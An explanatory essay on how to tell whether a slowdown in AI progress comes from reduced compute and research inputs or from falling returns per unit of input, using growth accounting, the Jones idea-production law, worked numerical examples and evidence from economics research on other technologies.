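# Telling apart the causes of a slowdown in AI progress: fewer inputs or lower returns per unit of input

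## What could make AI progress slow down?

A slowdown in AI progress is a fall in the rate at which AI systems become more capable. It can happen because developers use fewer inputs (less computing power, fewer researchers) or because each unit of input yields less than before. Economists have been separating the same two causes for whole economies since the 1950s. Their method, growth accounting, compares the growth of output with the growth of inputs and attributes the rest to productivity. Forecasters have applied the method to AI, although developers keep much of their input data private and there is no agreed unit of output.

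Suppose a team of 100 people improves some system by 10% a year, and the next year the improvement is only 5%. Perhaps the company moved half the team to other work, and the 50 who stayed found as much per head as before. Or perhaps all 100 stayed and found half as much. Anyone who looks only at the system sees the same 5%, but the forecasts for the following year differ. A company that moved 50 people away can bring them back and expect about 10% again. A company whose full team found less has nobody to bring back. It would have to employ 200 people to get its 10%, and 400 the year after if the yield per head halves once more. (This assumes that results rise in proportion to headcount, which real research need not do.)

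The loss from moving 50 people away is an input effect, the part of a change in pace that comes from a change in the amount of compute or research labour, with the relation between inputs and progress held fixed. The loss when 100 people find half as much is a productivity effect, the part that comes from a change in how much progress each unit of input yields. Most real slowdowns would presumably involve both.

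### From money to capability

The inputs to AI progress start as money, which buys chips and pays staff. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* defines "compute" as the specialised chips, data centres and power that AI models need. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and related infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, nearly four times what it spent in the same months of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic runs its chips as one pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between uses, so readers of its accounts cannot tell how much computing power its researchers had.

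Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, counts only the final run, which produces the released model. Experiment compute is what a developer uses to try out ideas, for instance in small runs that test a new method before a large run uses it.

Most R&D compute spending goes to work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share spent on final runs at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Much of the rest goes to experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that the developers never release. Final runs probably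 account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

Training compute and total research spending can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, even as its spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who tracked only training compute would have recorded a drop in inputs and missed the increase in spending.

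Researchers use experiment compute and their own labour to find better ways of training models. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. A standard example is the move from LSTMs, an older neural network design, to the Transformers behind today's language models. The term "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading, because better training data also lowers the compute requirement. In an explainer, Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" and suggests that data may account for most of the gain.

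Effective compute combines the two sources by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. If today's methods need a third of the operations that the reference year's methods needed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁶. The multiplication assumes that an improvement saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Some improvements save more in larger runs, so part of the apparent gain in algorithmic efficiency is due to the growth of training compute.

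*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which effective compute determines capability and experiment compute determines how fast algorithms improve. The main model leaves out researchers because compute is plausibly the tighter constraint, and human labour appears only in an appendix. As a result, a hiring freeze cannot slow progress in the main model.

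The remaining factor is research productivity, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the research input that produced it. Suppose a laboratory triples its efficiency in one year, then doubles its research input and triples its efficiency again the next year. Its pace of progress is unchanged, but its research productivity has halved. Falling productivity therefore doesn't slow progress if inputs grow fast enough to offset it. Progress can also slow without any cut in inputs. If ideas get harder to find, as Whitfill and colleagues allow in their model, a constant research input will produce smaller efficiency gains each year.

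A research team of constant size keeps finding improvements, though fewer of them, but a developer that trains every new model with the same number of operations gets no further gain from training compute. All of its further progress has to come from better algorithms.

### Why the cause matters

A shortage of inputs may end when money, chips or permission become available again, and forecasters can often estimate when that will be. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data centre, two to three to build a very large power plant, and four to five to build a new cutting-edge chip factory. Purchases also give forecasters evidence. Anthropic links its 2026 results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and Tom's Hardware counts roughly $800 billion in further commitments running as late as 2036.

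If returns have fallen, they tend to stay down, because the new ideas needed to raise them can't be bought on a schedule. Extra spending still helps, but it buys less progress than the same sum did before. A forecaster who mistakes falling returns for a shortage of inputs will predict a rebound that does not come. The opposite mistake is to write off a technology when progress has slowed only because a factory has not been built yet.

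This is only a tendency. A new method can raise returns suddenly, and a shortage that can only be fixed by building new chip factories lasts about five years. The causes also affect each other. Epoch AI expects investors to raise spending in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to look at the returns from each step before paying for the next. If those returns are disappointing, investors will stop the funding. The figures would then show a fall in inputs, but waiting for inputs to recover would be a mistake, because poor returns caused the fall.

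The cause of a change in pace matters for rules as well as forecasts, including when progress speeds up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. The threshold is crossed if progress runs at twice its fastest earlier sustained rate and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

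METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to determine from inside Anthropic what caused a change in the pace of AI progress. It found that the pace had roughly doubled and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

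### Fewer inputs

Chip supply is the most obvious possible cause, and its growth has slowed. By Epoch AI's count, the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. This drop alone does not show a shortage, because the stock of chips is still expanding quickly and 2023 was an exceptional year, when buyers rushed to get Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

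Growth in compute may slow further as projects get bigger. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. OpenAI's compute was then growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. There is no clear sign of this slowdown yet. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

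Power is part of the same problem, because the largest data centres need their own power plants. Developers are also limited in how long they can train a model. Frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and on the current trend runs would reach that length around 2027. Developers could then use more chips instead of longer runs, if they can get them.

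A shortage of capital could also slow progress. In June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Past that point, the companies have to draw on reserves or outside money, and their spending depends more on whether lenders and shareholders are willing to support it.

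Hiring could slow as well. Whitfill and colleagues cite a growth rate of 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI's staff. At that rate, the company would be about ten times as large after five years. Developers may also hold back on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Such a pause would deliberately reduce inputs, and developers could later restore them.

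### Lower returns

Ideas may get harder to find because researchers take the easy improvements first. Each tenfold increase in training compute may also add less capability than the one before. Whitfill and colleagues looked for this second effect in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers trained several sizes with nearly the same methods. They compared training compute with METR's time horizon, which measures how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a stated probability. If a plot of the two on logarithmic scales is a straight line, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor.

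The line was fairly straight over about four orders of magnitude but levelled off at the top. This may be partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, which left the largest model with little data for its size. Correcting for this improved the fit, but a slight bend remained, which Whitfill and colleagues treat as weak evidence of falling returns. These results cover only two families of models, both well behind the 2026 frontier, so they cannot support a much stronger conclusion.

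The Llama case also shows that a shortage of one input can look like a falling return on another. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Epoch AI projects that it will grow by only half by 2030. If text runs short, extra compute will improve models less, and anyone who counts only compute will mistake the shortage for a fall in productivity.

If a company kept all 100 people on a research team but took away half their chips, the team would run fewer experiments and probably find less. A forecaster who counted only researchers would conclude that ideas had become harder to find, when the cause was the loss of chips.

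Staff quality raises a similar difficulty. A company that hires quickly may have to accept less able researchers, which lowers the average output per researcher even if ideas are no harder to find. This decline counts as lower productivity if input is measured by headcount, but some of it counts as lower input if staff are weighted by ability. The remedy then changes from finding a new research direction to hiring better researchers.

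### A change in the measurement

Progress may also appear to slow when neither the inputs nor the returns have changed. Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, and Epoch AI notes that scores approach the maximum too quickly for a benchmark to track a long trend. If a system answers 96 out of 100 questions correctly, its successor can answer at most four more, however much better it is. Rising scores may also hide a real slowdown, because developers can tune a model to do well on a test without a matching gain in ordinary use.

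## How can a change of pace be split into inputs and returns?

A forecaster with a sound measure of capability can split a change of pace in two steps. The first is to estimate how much of the growth in capability came from training compute and how much from better algorithms. If algorithmic progress slowed, the second is to estimate how much of that slowdown came from reduced research input and how much from lower returns per unit of input.

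Both steps use logarithmic growth rates, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If one quantity triples in a year and another grows 1.5-fold, their growth rates are ln 3 (about 1.10) and ln 1.5 (about 0.41). Their product grows 4.5-fold, and its growth rate is ln 4.5 (about 1.50), the sum of the two. Below, g_X is the logarithmic growth rate of X.

### Compute and algorithms

Write Y for capability, C for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency, so that effective compute is A × C. Whitfill and colleagues assume only that capability depends on effective compute through some smooth function. When effective compute rises by 1%, capability then rises by γ%, where γ is the scale elasticity. Effective compute grows at the rate g_C + g_A, so

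g_Y = γ (g_C + g_A)

The size of γ depends on the measure of capability. For METR's time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 0.45, so doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. They find that tenfold more compute adds about 15 points.

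Suppose training compute quadruples every year, algorithmic efficiency triples and γ is 0.45. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year and capability about 3.06-fold. If capability growth drops to 2.24-fold one year, training compute may have only doubled, algorithmic efficiency may have risen only 1.5-fold, or both may have grown as before while γ fell to about 0.32. Slower growth in training compute is an input effect, and a lower γ is a productivity effect. Slower growth in algorithmic efficiency could be either, so the second step is necessary.

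Nobody observes A directly. Forecasters measure capability, estimate training compute, and attribute to algorithms whatever growth is left over:

g_A = g_Y/γ − g_C

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the productivity residual in growth accounting. Any error in the compute estimate therefore carries over into the estimate of algorithmic progress. If training compute slowed from fourfold to twofold growth a year and a forecaster still assumed fourfold, the formula would give algorithmic progress of 1.5-fold a year when it was actually threefold. The forecaster would wrongly report a sharp slowdown in algorithmic progress.

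The formula also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can mislead, using an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of A and training compute. If A is 10 and training compute is 4, capability is 16. Doubling A doesn't change capability, but doubling training compute raises it to 64. An analyst who divides capability by compute then gets 8, up from 4, and concludes that algorithms became twice as efficient, though only the compute changed. Cunningham and colleagues regard the scale-free formula as wrong for past AI progress, but they still use it in their calibration because there is little data to support a better one.

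### The Jones law

The second step needs a relation between research and algorithmic progress. Most of the work on AI borrows it from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, which modified an earlier model of how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Applied to AI, the Jones law is

g_A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here I is research input (researchers, experiment compute or both), and the exponent λ describes how the growth rate of efficiency responds when more input is used at the same time. Doubling the input doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work.

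The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. At a β of 0.5, every doubling of efficiency cuts by 29% the growth rate that a given input can produce. If β is zero, past progress doesn't affect how hard further progress is, and if β is negative, past progress makes further progress easier.

The remaining symbol, θ, covers everything else that affects how well research works. A faster way of checking experiments would raise it.

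The value of θ depends on what the forecaster counts as input. Cunningham and colleagues count AI systems that do research as input, along with human researchers and experiment compute. A forecaster who counts only the humans and the experiment compute would record the help from AI as a rise in θ. Both choices are valid, but the first attributes the same speed-up to inputs and the second attributes it to productivity.

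To combine the growth rates of several inputs, Cunningham and colleagues weight each one by the input's share of research spending. For example, a developer might spend a third of its research money on staff and two thirds on experiment compute. If the number of staff doubles in a year and compute triples, research input grows about 2.6-fold. These weights are correct if the developer divides its budget so well that moving a dollar from chips to salaries would not buy more progress.

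To see how the pace changes over time, take logarithms of the Jones law:

ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

Differentiating with respect to time gives

d ln g_A/dt = λ g_I − β g_A + d ln θ/dt

The left side is the rate at which the pace speeds up or slows down. The input term, λ g_I, raises the pace as long as research input grows. The exhaustion term, −β g_A, lowers it as researchers use up the easier ideas. Any change in θ is added to these two terms.

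The law is an assumption about how research works, and the evidence for it is weaker than its wide use suggests. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recommend it for fields where exponentially growing input should eventually produce exponentially growing efficiency. But when they tried to choose an input measure by its fit to the data, often no measure did significantly better than assuming that inputs have no effect (λ = 0). A forecaster who uses the law to split a slowdown is therefore relying partly on a prior belief that research input matters. That belief is hard to doubt, but the size of the effect is less certain.

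### The steady state

The pace is constant when the input term and the exhaustion term cancel. If θ is constant too, this happens when λ g_I = β g_A, or

g_A = (λ/β) g_I

This is the steady state, and the ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If efficiency grows faster than the steady rate, the exhaustion term exceeds the input term and growth slows. If efficiency grows more slowly than that, ideas get harder to find at a slower rate and growth speeds up.

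If r is 1 and research input triples every year, efficiency also triples every year, but research productivity falls by two-thirds each year. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) describe this as having to run faster and faster to stay in place. They suggest that slower growth in research inputs may have contributed to the worldwide slowdown in productivity over the preceding fifteen years.

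The older growth models set β to zero, which removes the exhaustion term and leads to very different predictions. The pace then depends only on θ and the amount of input, so a research team of constant size could triple efficiency every year forever. Slower input growth alone would never lower the pace; the developer would have to cut the amount of research input. If λ is 0.5 and efficiency is tripling each year when input growth drops from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the pace still rises to 3.8-fold after a year, compared with 6.7-fold without the drop.

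In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, another 1995 paper, Jones tested models of this kind against US data. The models predict that lasting changes in what drives research cause lasting changes in growth. US growth rates showed no large lasting changes, so if the models were right, the drivers must have stayed constant or offset each other. Jones rejected many of the models on this ground. This is a reason not to start by assuming that β is zero for AI algorithms, though it doesn't prove that β is positive.

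A field that leaves its steady state takes time to reach a new one. Once the pace is close to its new level, the remaining gap halves about every ln 2/(λ g_I) years. Whitfill and colleagues put this half-life in months at current growth in compute, and slightly longer in a slowdown, so they leave the transition out of their forecasts. But the half-life is longer when λ is smaller. If research input triples every year, it is about eight months when λ is 1 and fifteen months when λ is 0.5. If input growth then slows to 1.5-fold a year, the half-life at λ = 0.5 rises to 3.4 years. The steady-state formula is therefore least reliable just after a sharp slowdown in inputs, which is when a forecaster would most want to use it.

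Another easy mistake is to assume a steady state where there is none. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, argued that rising education and research intensity put the American economy far from its steady state.

### Three slowdowns compared

Suppose, for illustration, that λ and β are both 0.5, and that research input and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. Setting both exponents to 0.5 just keeps the arithmetic simple. The tripling has some support, since Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of both at roughly threefold a year, which makes r about 1. But two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a METR (2026) note.

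Set A and I to 1 at the moment something changes, which makes θ equal to ln 3. Three things could go wrong:

- Research input goes on growing, but 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold.
- Research input still triples, but β rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so that each further gain in efficiency makes the next one harder to find than before.
- Research input still triples and β stays put, but θ halves once.

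Erdil and colleagues give the solution of the Jones law that the calculation needs:

A(t)^β = 1 + βθ × (the sum of I^λ over time, from 0 to t)

For the slower input growth, the sum over the first year is about 1.11. The square root of A is then 1 + 0.5 × 1.10 × 1.11 = 1.61, so A is 2.59. Research input has reached 1.5, with a square root of 1.22. The Jones law therefore gives a growth rate of 1.10 × 1.22/1.61, about 0.84, or 2.31-fold growth a year.

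The table gives the annualised pace, meaning the factor by which efficiency would grow in a year if the rate of that moment continued.

| What changes | At once | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input growth falls from 3x to 1.5x | 3.00x | 2.31x | 2.01x | 1.85x | 1.50x |
| β rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 3.00x | 2.27x | 2.05x | 1.95x | 1.84x |
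| θ halves once | 1.73x | 2.01x | 2.28x | 2.51x | 3.00x |

The first two rows are nearly the same for three years. In the second year after the change, efficiency grows 2.14-fold in both. Even after five years, the pace is 1.69-fold with slower input growth and 1.87-fold with the higher β. Nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to tell such paths apart. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of yearly algorithmic progress, for example, has a 95% interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

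Halving θ looks different, because the pace drops at once and then recovers. It recovers because slower progress leaves more of the easy ideas unused, while research input keeps growing. But a forecaster who sees this pattern still can't conclude that lower returns caused it. If research input suddenly fell to a quarter of its level and then went on tripling, the pace would follow the same path, because it varies with the square root of research input and so would also fall by half.

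Falling returns can also exactly reproduce the path with slower input growth. If research input keeps tripling while θ falls by 29% every year, the pace after one, two and three years is again 2.31-fold, 2.01-fold and 1.85-fold, because θ and I appear in the Jones law only in the product θ × I^λ. A perfect record of A could reveal that product at every moment, but not how much of it is input and how much is returns. Better benchmarks therefore can't separate the two, and the forecaster needs data on the inputs.

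Input data can't always separate the two causes either. Erdil and colleagues show that when input and efficiency both grow at constant rates, one can estimate the ratio λ/β from the data, but not either exponent separately. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the ratio is 1, and input growth falls to 1.5-fold. After one year the pace is 2.57-fold if both exponents are 0.25, 2.31-fold if they are 0.5, and 2.01-fold if they are 1. The pace eventually falls to 1.5-fold in all three cases, but a forecaster who expected 2.57-fold after one year and saw 2.01-fold would probably suspect that returns had fallen as well.

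Estimating the exponents separately requires a period when inputs and efficiency did not move together. By a rule of thumb from Erdil and colleagues, if the logarithms of the two have a correlation of 0.95, ten years of annual data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as one year would if the two were unrelated. A sudden change in research budgets is therefore useful to forecasters if it is recorded.

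### How the terms can mislead

Even a forecaster who has the input data and knows both exponents can easily blame the wrong cause. The next table adds up the terms of the differentiated Jones law over the first year after each change (totals may differ by 0.01 because of rounding).

| What changes | Input term | Exhaustion term | Change in θ | Total change in ln g_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (steady state) | +0.55 | −0.55 | 0 | 0 |
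| Input growth falls from 3x to 1.5x | +0.20 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.27 |
| β rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | +0.55 | −0.84 | 0 | −0.29 |
| θ halves once | +0.55 | −0.31 | −0.69 | −0.46 |

In the row where input growth falls, that fall causes the slowdown, because nothing else in the example changed. But the input term is positive, and the exhaustion term is negative and larger. Someone who reads only this row would say that inputs helped and ideas got harder to find, and would wrongly conclude that falling productivity caused the slowdown.

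The forecaster can avoid this mistake by comparing the row with the steady state. The input term fell from +0.55 to +0.20, a loss of 0.35. The exhaustion term went from −0.55 to −0.48, so exhaustion became slightly milder. The whole slowdown therefore comes from inputs, and the milder exhaustion offsets a little of it. This is consistent with research productivity, which fell by about half that year but would have fallen by two thirds if inputs had kept tripling.

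Bloom and colleagues encountered a real example of this problem in computer chips. Although chips had the lowest β they estimated for any case, research productivity there fell quickly because research effort had grown so fast.

Another shortcut leads to the opposite mistake. In a steady state, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input, so forecasters often estimate r by dividing the two. In the first year of slower input growth, efficiency grows 2.59-fold and input 1.5-fold. Dividing their log growth rates gives 0.95/0.41, or about 2.3, although the true value is still 1. A forecaster using this shortcut would conclude that returns to research had more than doubled, while one who read the signs of the two terms would conclude from the same year that they had collapsed.

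The division fails because input growth dropped at once, while the pace of progress adjusts slowly. Cunningham and colleagues limit the method to steady or near-steady growth and list measuring returns outside the steady state as future work.

### Two ways to make the split

The trouble comes from mixing up two questions. One is how much each term added to the change in pace over some period. An arithmetical split answers this by comparing actual input growth with no growth. By that standard, 1.5-fold growth in research input did help, because if input had stopped growing, the pace after one year would have been 2.03-fold instead of 2.31-fold.

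A counterfactual split estimates what the pace would have been if one of the causes had not occurred. The forecaster first estimates θ, β and λ from the period before the slowdown, then calculates a pace by putting the actual research inputs into the Jones law with those old values. The input effect is the pace that the old input growth would have produced minus this calculated pace. The productivity effect is the calculated pace minus the actual pace, though this gap also includes any errors in the data or in the law.

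For the fall in input growth, the calculation with the old values gives 2.31-fold growth after a year. This matches the actual figure, so the whole slowdown is an input effect. For the rise in β, the same calculation gives threefold growth, but the actual figure is 2.27-fold, so the whole slowdown is a productivity effect. Here, "holding the relation fixed" means holding θ, β and λ fixed. Research productivity still falls, because a fixed β makes it fall whenever efficiency rises.

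The counterfactual split has its own weakness, which is that when both causes act at once, their separate effects may not add up to the actual loss. Suppose input growth falls to 1.5-fold and β rises to 0.9 at the same time. The pace after one year is 1.90-fold, and in logarithms the growth rate has dropped from 1.10 to 0.64, a loss of 0.46. The fall in input growth alone would have reduced it by 0.26, and the rise in β alone by 0.28. These add up to 0.54, more than the actual loss, because the higher β reduces returns more slowly when progress is slower.

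The share of the slowdown assigned to inputs then depends on the order of the changes. A forecaster who changes the inputs first assigns them 57%, and one who changes β first assigns them 39%. Averaging the two gives 48%, which is a reasonable convention rather than an empirical finding. A single percentage for inputs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the forecaster treated the overlap.

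The counterfactual also depends on how fast the forecaster thinks inputs would otherwise have grown. If inputs grew 1.5-fold, a forecaster who had expected them to keep tripling would find a much larger input effect than one who had expected them only to double.

This kind of calculation also applies to a recovery. If research input starts tripling again after one year of slower growth, the pace rises from 2.31-fold to only 2.53-fold in the following year, still below the old threefold rate. If the developer also makes up the lost ground by immediately doubling its research input from 1.5 to 3, the pace rises to about 3.26-fold. This is above the old rate because the slow year left more of the easier ideas still to be found.

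A developer needs time to turn new chips into research results and those results into a finished model, so input records should change some months before capability does. The table below ignores this delay, treats the causes one at a time, and assumes that β is positive. To detect a fall in γ, a forecaster needs a comparison like the one Whitfill and colleagues made within the Llama and Qwen families.

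| Cause | Input records | Pace of progress | What restores the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows more slowly | Lower g_C | Capability growth drops at once, and g_A is unchanged | The old growth of training compute |
| Research input grows more slowly | Lower g_I | g_A slides to a lower steady rate | The old growth of research input |
| Research input drops once | A single step down in I | g_A drops at once, then recovers | Time, or sooner if the lost input returns |
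| θ drops once | No change | g_A drops at once, then recovers | Time, or sooner with extra input |
| θ keeps falling | No change | g_A slides to a lower steady rate | An end to the fall in θ, or faster input growth |
| β rises | No change | g_A slides to a lower steady rate | Permanently faster input growth (7.2-fold a year in the example) |
| γ falls | No change | Capability growth drops, and g_A is unchanged | Faster growth of effective compute |

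## What did economists find when they made this split for other technologies?

In most technologies that economists have studied, research effort has grown much faster than the pace of progress. The best-known evidence comes from a 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues in the *American Economic Review*. They divided each technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, and found that this ratio, which they call research productivity, fell in nearly every case.

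### Turning money into researchers

The data usually record research spending rather than staff, so Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the effective number of researchers, which is the number of graduates whose salaries the whole budget would cover. In an example from Clancy's OECD essay *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, an industry spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 a year, and later $80 million when they earn $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers both times, even if half the money goes on equipment.

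Without this step, rising pay would look like rising effort, and research productivity would appear to fall even if a team of constant size kept making progress at the same pace.

The table gives results for several cases. For the US economy, the measure of technology is total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional labour and capital don't explain. For chips, it is the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles about every two years (Moore's law).

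| Technology | Period | Effective researchers | Research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | rose 23-fold | fell 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | rose 18-fold | fell 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yield (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | rose 23-fold | fell 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn yield (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | rose 5.3-fold | fell 12-fold | 4.5 |
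| Cotton yield (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | rose 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold | −0.9 |

Most of these falls in research productivity reflect growing effort rather than slowing progress. Bloom and colleagues treat the growth in transistor counts as constant, at 35% a year, so research productivity falls 18-fold because effort rose 18-fold. In the US economy, rising effort accounts for a factor of 23 and slower growth for the remaining factor of 1.8.

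These figures therefore mainly explain why progress didn't speed up, rather than why it might slow down. Under the Jones law, a fixed positive β is enough to produce an 18-fold fall, so the fall does not by itself count as a productivity effect.

The size of β matters more for forecasts. Bloom and colleagues calculate it by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, that is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. But anything that lowers output per researcher raises this estimate of β, even if ideas have not become harder to find. For example, Bloom and colleagues mention that companies may have switched to defensive research that protects their market position.

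### Percentages or bushels

US corn yields rose from roughly 100 bushels per acre in 1980 to 150 in 2008. According to Clancy, yields grew by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, while American agricultural research stayed about level. The growth rate therefore slowed from 1.5% to 1.0% a year. By the standard of Bloom and colleagues, ideas got harder to find, because the same effort produced a smaller percentage gain. Their critics answer that the same effort added the same number of bushels per acre, so ideas did not get harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* similarly asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

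Bloom and colleagues measured progress in percentages because, in standard growth models, incomes grow at a steady rate when technology improves by a steady percentage. They admit that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

The two sides disagree about which β in the Jones law counts as "no harder". β is 0 if a constant team raises the yield by a constant percentage each year. It is 1 if the team adds a constant number of bushels each year, because the growth rate then halves each time the yield doubles. The critics would say that ideas are getting harder to find only if β is above 1. By that test, chip ideas became easier to find, since at a β of 0.2 a constant team would have added more transistors each year than the year before. For the US economy, β is 3.4, so ideas got harder to find by either test.

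The level research effort in Clancy's corn example is for American agricultural research as a whole. Bloom and colleagues find that research on corn yields alone grew at least fivefold between 1969 and 2009. Some of that growth may have come before 1980, but if the rest was substantial, the steady gain of 1.5 bushels a year also took more and more researchers.

Clancy notes that chip companies also do a lot of research on saving energy. A calculation based on transistor counts includes the cost of this research but not its results, so it overstates the fall in research productivity.

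Some critics also argue that most progress comes from new kinds of technology, which studies of existing technologies miss. A study of horse breeding, for example, would miss the car. Bloom and colleagues reply that their figures for the whole economy include the gains from new technologies and still show a steep fall in research productivity.

### Less able recruits

*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates how much the growth of the US research profession has lowered the average ability of its researchers. Between 1960 and 2017, the number of US researchers rose about sixfold, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

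Nobody can observe research ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. People who move from research to other jobs earn less than researchers who stay, which suggests that people on the margin between research and other work are less able than the average researcher. The spread of researchers' earnings has also widened, as we would expect if less able people had become researchers.

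They estimate from these patterns that average ability fell by 49%. It fell mainly because college education expanded, which brought less able people into the pool of potential researchers.

This kind of decline stops once researchers no longer grow as a share of the workforce, but ideas that have become hard to find stay hard to find, so the distinction greatly affects long-run forecasts. Without correcting for ability, the data that Ekerdt and Wu use give a β of about 1.8. With the correction, the predicted long-run growth rate is 1.85 times as high, which implies a β of about 1. In a later version with data up to 2021, Ekerdt and Wu conclude that the true decline in research productivity is half what earlier work had found.

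Bloom and colleagues believed that their method already accounted for differences in researchers' ability, because less able researchers earn less, so hiring them raises spending proportionally less than headcount. But Ekerdt and Wu point out that the method then divides spending by an average wage, which undoes the correction.

Suppose a company employs 100 researchers at $100,000 each and hires another 100 who are half as able, at $50,000 each. Its spending rises from $10 million to $15 million. Dividing that by the original wage correctly gives the equivalent of 150 researchers of the original quality. Dividing it by the new average wage of $75,000 gives 200, which ignores the new recruits' lower ability.

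Bloom and colleagues use the wage of male graduates in general, so the example doesn't match their method exactly. They acknowledge that the average ability of graduates may have fallen as more people went to college. As a check, they divided by GDP per person instead of the wage and got similar results.

Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add evidence that doesn't depend on pay. They compare two groups of Americans from surveys that began in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied aptitude scores, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Patent data show a similar decline. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent.

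### More to learn

Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge another possible explanation for the fall in citations. In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the Jones law) argued that as a field accumulates results, newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything, which he called the burden of knowledge. His evidence was that inventors' age at first patent had risen and research teams had grown.

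A researcher who studies for two more years has two fewer years to make discoveries. Researchers can save time by specialising, but then they need colleagues who know the rest, and a project that once took one person may take three. Either way, output per researcher falls, even if researchers are as able as before and as many discoveries remain.

The burden of knowledge grows with the stock of knowledge, so it persists even when hiring levels off. In the Jones law it therefore raises β, just as a shortage of easy ideas does. Better teaching could lighten the burden, but it wouldn't replace the easy discoveries that researchers had already made.

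### From ideas to growth

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses patents to measure ideas. It finds that American firms now produce more patents per unit of research input than they did four decades ago. Firms whose patenting grows faster also raise their labour productivity faster, and this link has stayed fairly steady. The growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined.

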